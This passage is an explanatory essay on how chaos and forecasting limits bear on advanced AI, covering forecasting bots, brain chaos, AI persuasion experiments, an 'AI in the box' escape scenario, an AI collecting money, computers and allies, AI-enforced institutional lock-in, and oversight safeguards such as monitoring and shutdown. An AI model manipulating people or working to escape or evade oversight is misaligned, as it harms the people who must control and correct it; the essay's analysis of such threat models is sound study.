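Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because bots have matched the best human forecasters without clearly beating them. But equal scores don't show that bots or people have reached a limit, since a steadily improving bot would also match the best people at some point. Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years. If bots stop improving at about the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right.

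The summer scores already give some reason to doubt that both teams are at the limit. If both had made the best possible use of all the available information, they would have given the same probabilities and scored the same on every question. The difference between their scores varied widely from question to question, so at least one team could have done better.

These contests mostly test forecasts a few months ahead, so they reveal little about longer ones. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster said 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three forecasters could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody can check until 2040.

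An AI can also gain an advantage by being faster, even if it is no more accurate. One company founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. A bot can look for mistakes in hundreds of such markets each week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this success, because the AI had already made the easiest profits and similar bots had begun to compete.

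### Is the brain too chaotic to predict or copy?

Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. The best evidence comes from small groups of nerve cells. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments in which a light flashes at the retina. Below 9 flashes per second, the retina responds to each flash the same way. Above 9, the response repeats every two flashes, above 12 it repeats every four, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but settles into a regular rhythm when the animal recognises a smell.

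The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is mixed. Recordings during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, but researchers disagree about normal activity, which could be noise or chaos in many variables. The neuroscientist Taro Toyoizumi says the question is still open (RIKEN, 2024). In *A week in the life of the human brain*, Wang analysed 3 to 12 days of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 20 people. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted behaviour, with bursts of chaotic activity when the behaviour changed.

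AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. The time depends on the kind of brain activity. During a seizure, the brain loses one bit of information about its earlier state every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so someone who knew that state to one part in a million (20 bits) could predict its activity for 6 to 10 seconds. In one group of guinea pig cells, the same precision would allow predictions for only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

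Such a short horizon rules out a long, exact forecast of every nerve signal, but it still allows some predictions about what a person will do. For example, most people will give their own name when asked, whatever their individual neurons are doing.

Chaos could also make a brain harder to simulate in detail on a computer. Any simulation has to leave out detail below some scale. If single neurons amplify differences between their proteins, a model built from simplified neurons may leave out something that matters. Estimates of the computing power needed range from about 10¹² operations per second, if simple neurons are enough, to 10⁴³ if the model has to include the random motion of molecules.

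This is a problem for anyone who wants to predict one particular person, but perhaps not for someone who only wants a machine that thinks as well as a person. Such a machine needs to behave like a typical brain, and two perfect copies of one brain would soon diverge anyway. If the brain uses chaos only as a source of variety, a random number generator could replace it, as random variations stand in for storms in coarse weather models. Heninger and Johnson think it plausible that the brain amplifies quantum effects in a way that an ordinary computer can't reproduce, but they know of no evidence for special quantum effects in the human brain.

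They also argue that chaos would make people harder to manipulate, because a superintelligence couldn't test thousands of sentences on an exact copy of someone and then use the one that worked. But human fraudsters don't need a copy either. They rely on common weaknesses, adjust their story after each answer, and can try many people. If each target has a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one of 500 gives in is 99.3%.

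How far persuasion can go is an empirical question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than human debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people in many persuasion tests have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded, for example because they are asked only whether they believe a claim. Such tests can't show whether an AI could talk someone into seriously harming their own interests. AI Impacts suggested looking at the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but had not done so.

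### Which plans need a long forecast?

The AI in the box has to get every step right in advance, because it can do nothing after the first remark. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 12% of the time. If the planner can notice a failed step and retry it once, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan works 82% of the time.

| Kind of plan | Example | Forecast it needs |
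|---|---|---|
| One action with no later correction | A remark meant to start a chain of events lasting years | Exact, over the whole chain |
| Frequent correction | Running a company through weekly decisions | Accurate until the next correction takes effect |
| A goal that many paths reach | Becoming rich in any of several industries | Rough odds |
| Large reserves | Storing enough food for any likely drought | The range of likely outcomes |

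Chaos rules out only the first kind of plan in the table, and only when its chain extends beyond the predictability horizon. Money, computers and allies are useful in almost any future, so a planner could collect them without knowing which future will come. A planner with faster reactions or stronger interventions can also manage with worse forecasts.

To make corrections, however, the planner has to stay in contact with whatever it is trying to control, which gives people more chances to notice and resist. They can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose, for example by using dice to choose when guards make their rounds. Steering a whole society in detail would be especially hard, because the conditions for feedback control often don't hold there.

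### Could AI keep an institution unchanged for a million years?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI at least as capable as people at nearly all mental work could make some institutions stable for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions drift as their members die, change their minds or lose power. An institution run by AI could store an exact record of its goals and keep checking its staff against that record.

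Digital copying makes the storage part fairly easy. For illustration, suppose an institution keeps seven copies of a billion-bit record, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Every year, the institution compares the copies and restores each bit to the majority value. An error survives only if at least four of the seven copies flip at the same place in the same year, which has a probability of about

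35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻²³

for each bit. Over a million years, the chance of even one lasting error in the whole record is about 1 in 30 million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so a fault or an attack that hits them all at once would be far more dangerous.

Even if the record stays intact, later AI systems may interpret it differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could also store minds that understand the goals, and restart them to settle new questions. If the copies in use drifted, the institution could replace them with the originals. The institution only has to detect each problem and respond before it becomes too large to fix, which doesn't require forecasting what will happen in a million years.

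Rivals are the greater obstacle to such stability. Finnveden and colleagues claim it only for an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create and that can defend itself. They argue that this is technically possible but don't claim that it is likely. If such an institution were created, the broad shape of the distant future could become easier to predict, although the weather would not.

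### The same limits for people who oversee AI

The people responsible for an AI system can't trace all the consequences of its actions either, even if they understand the system perfectly, because its actions affect markets, epidemics and other people, where small differences can grow. An AI that wants to do good faces the same limit, so its promises about the distant future deserve no more trust than its forecasts.

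Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI chief executive proposing a strategy that produces results only after many years and has no simple explanation. The company's board would have to follow it blindly. If an AI adviser instead recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the board can soon check whether market share is growing.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards that work without a long forecast, such as continuous monitoring, automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety threshold, and designs that let people reverse its actions. Reversibility matters most, because detecting a problem early helps little if nobody can undo the damage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they compare planning for the world after advanced AI to planning at the start of the Industrial Revolution. People then could usefully have prepared for an industrial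 society, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

An AI's immediate behaviour is easier to study than its long-run effects. Developers can save a copy of the system and test it in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. But these tests cover only situations the developers think of, and users will put the system in others that nobody could have forecast.
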